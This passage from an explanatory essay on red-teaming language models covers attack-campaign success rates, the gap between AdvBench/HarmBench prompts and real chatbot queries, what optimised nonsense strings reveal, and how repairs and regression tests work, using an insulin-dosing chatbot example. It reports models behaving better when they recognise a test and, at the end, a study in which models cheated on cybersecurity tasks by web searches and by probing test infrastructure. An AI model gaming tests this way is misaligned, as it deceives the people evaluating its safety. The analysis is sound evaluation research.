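Testers can learn $q_1$ by running the campaign against a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate. The rate may also overstate how often a campaign would succeed against a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Fixed tests have a related weakness because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, it is hard to tell whether training made models safer or just taught them to do well on the published alignment benchmarks.

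Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company, and the analysis makes a skilled attack campaign look more worthwhile than a large fixed test. Readers can check the formulas, but the campaign success rates are illustrations and don't describe any real procedure. It is unclear whether real campaigns distinguish safe models from unsafe ones nearly as well as in the 90% and 10% example.

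### Attack benchmarks and real queries

Even a large, clean test gives evidence only about the kind of prompt it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public set of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had an average textual similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Comparing meanings instead of words gave almost the same result.

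Lists of harmful requests differ from everyday questions, so a chatbot could refuse all 520 AdvBench requests and still give dangerous answers to most questions about insulin if nothing in the test resembled them. Without some reason to think that behavior on one kind of prompt predicts behavior on the other, a perfect score on the test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

The real queries in the comparison mostly came from ordinary users, so it doesn't show that the benchmarks imitate attacks poorly. An attack benchmark may differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one more urgent than adding prompts to the existing benchmarks.

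### Whether an unnatural prompt reveals anything about the model

Suppose a search agent discovers that a string of meaningless characters makes the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose, even when the user says that the child has just had insulin. Engineers might dismiss the finding because no parent would type the string, or they might argue that the string has exposed something about the model that also puts parents at risk. The argument that parents are at risk needs four premises.

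A found failure is evidence that the model gave dangerous advice, but the judge may have been wrong. Strange prompts can produce confused replies, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges sometimes count these as successful attacks. A fluent reply could also have been a rare result of random sampling. Engineers can check for both problems with fairly little effort by rerunning the prompt and having a clinician read the replies. If a false finding would pass that check only 5% of the time, passing it multiplies the odds that the model can produce such advice by up to 20.

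*The advice came from the model, not from the prompt.* A prompt that contains a dangerous dose and asks the chatbot to repeat it would work on almost any model. The meaningless string contains no dose, so this premise looks safer here, but the search may still exploit something that all current models have in common. The theorem by Ford and colleagues gives a similar result for image classifiers: errors in random noise guarantee that other errors lie nearby. Once engineers know the error rate in noise, they learn little about that particular classifier from one more altered image. Trying the same string on several other models would show whether they share the weakness, though the chatbot has it either way.

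*The same weakness is at work when the model reads ordinary messages.* This premise is the most open to doubt. The model's weights don't change between messages, but a strange string may push its internal activity into a state that ordinary text never produces. The experiment by Addepalli and colleagues gives this objection some support, because defences that stopped most optimised prompts had little effect on natural questions about the same subjects. This suggests that the two can succeed for different reasons. Engineers could test the premise by repairing whatever the string exploits and checking whether dangerous answers to ordinary insulin questions also become rarer.

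*Ordinary messages activate the weakness often enough to matter.* Even if a few parents' messages trigger the same fault, such messages may be extremely rare. The search's success rate doesn't measure how common they are, just as AutoElicit's success rates on selected tasks aren't failure rates for users. Engineers would have to look for the fault in a sample of real conversations, for example by replaying them with the new model.

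A failure found with an unnatural prompt is direct evidence about attacks, but for ordinary use it is only a reason to investigate further. An attacker who wants the dangerous reply can paste in the prompt. The finding therefore matters if the reply is real and useful to the attacker, even if no ordinary user would write that prompt and ordinary messages don't trigger the same fault.

### Repairing what the search found

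A repair can remove most of the risk to ordinary users and hardly any of the risk from attackers. Suppose three independent causes trigger the same failure, and cause $i$ occurs in a share $p_i$ of conversations and leads to failure with probability $e_i$. If engineers eliminate cause 1, the remaining failure rate in ordinary use is a sum, while the success rate of an attacker who knows all the causes is a maximum:

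$$R_{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_{i \ne 1} p_i\, e_i, \qquad R_{\text{attack}} = \max_{i \ne 1}\, e_i.$$

If three causes of a failure occur in 90, 9 and 1 of every million conversations, and each leads to failure half the time, removing the most common one cuts failures in ordinary use from 50 per million to 5. An attacker can switch to another cause and still succeed half the time. The fix protects against attackers only to the extent that the next cause is harder to find or exploit.

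For a car, a repair that covers only one situation can be reasonable. If the emergency brake reacts to the reflection from one glass building on a winter morning, and engineers have good evidence that such reflections are rare elsewhere, they could mark the building on the car's map. Marking it wouldn't cause natural reflections to appear in other places. But a saboteur with a mirror could recreate the reflection anywhere, so the engineers would have to make the car better at recognising reflections to protect it against sabotage.

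Blocking one exact message to a chatbot protects almost nobody, because the next parent will word the question differently. A better repair is to have the chatbot ask when the child last had insulin before it discusses a dose. Healey and colleagues found that mentioning a recent dose or meal made the dangerous advice very rare, which suggests that this repair could work. It relies on parents answering truthfully, which they have good reason to do, but an attacker who wants the dangerous advice can claim that the last dose was many hours ago. Refusing all questions about insulin would stop that attacker but would also deny help to every parent who needs it.

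Engineers need a record of more than the message and the reply to choose a repair. The Microsoft framework by Zhang and colleagues stores how severe each failure is, how far the damage could spread and how reproducible the failure seems. It also records whether the search agent used an existing benchmark probe unchanged or adapted it. Engineers can then turn old findings into regression tests and rerun them after every change to the model or product.

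A passed regression test shows that the old input no longer causes the failure, but the cause may still be there. Kaur distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings from one that avoids the harm however someone asks. To tell them apart, testers need reworded versions of the prompt and types of attack that the developers didn't use in the repair.

Kouremetis tested a repair that used only instructions. He told the models to solve the cybersecurity tasks legitimately and not to search the internet for solutions. When they still cheated, he used a stricter prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.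 When the instructions discouraged one shortcut, some models took another while trying to complete their task, without an outside attacker searching for it.
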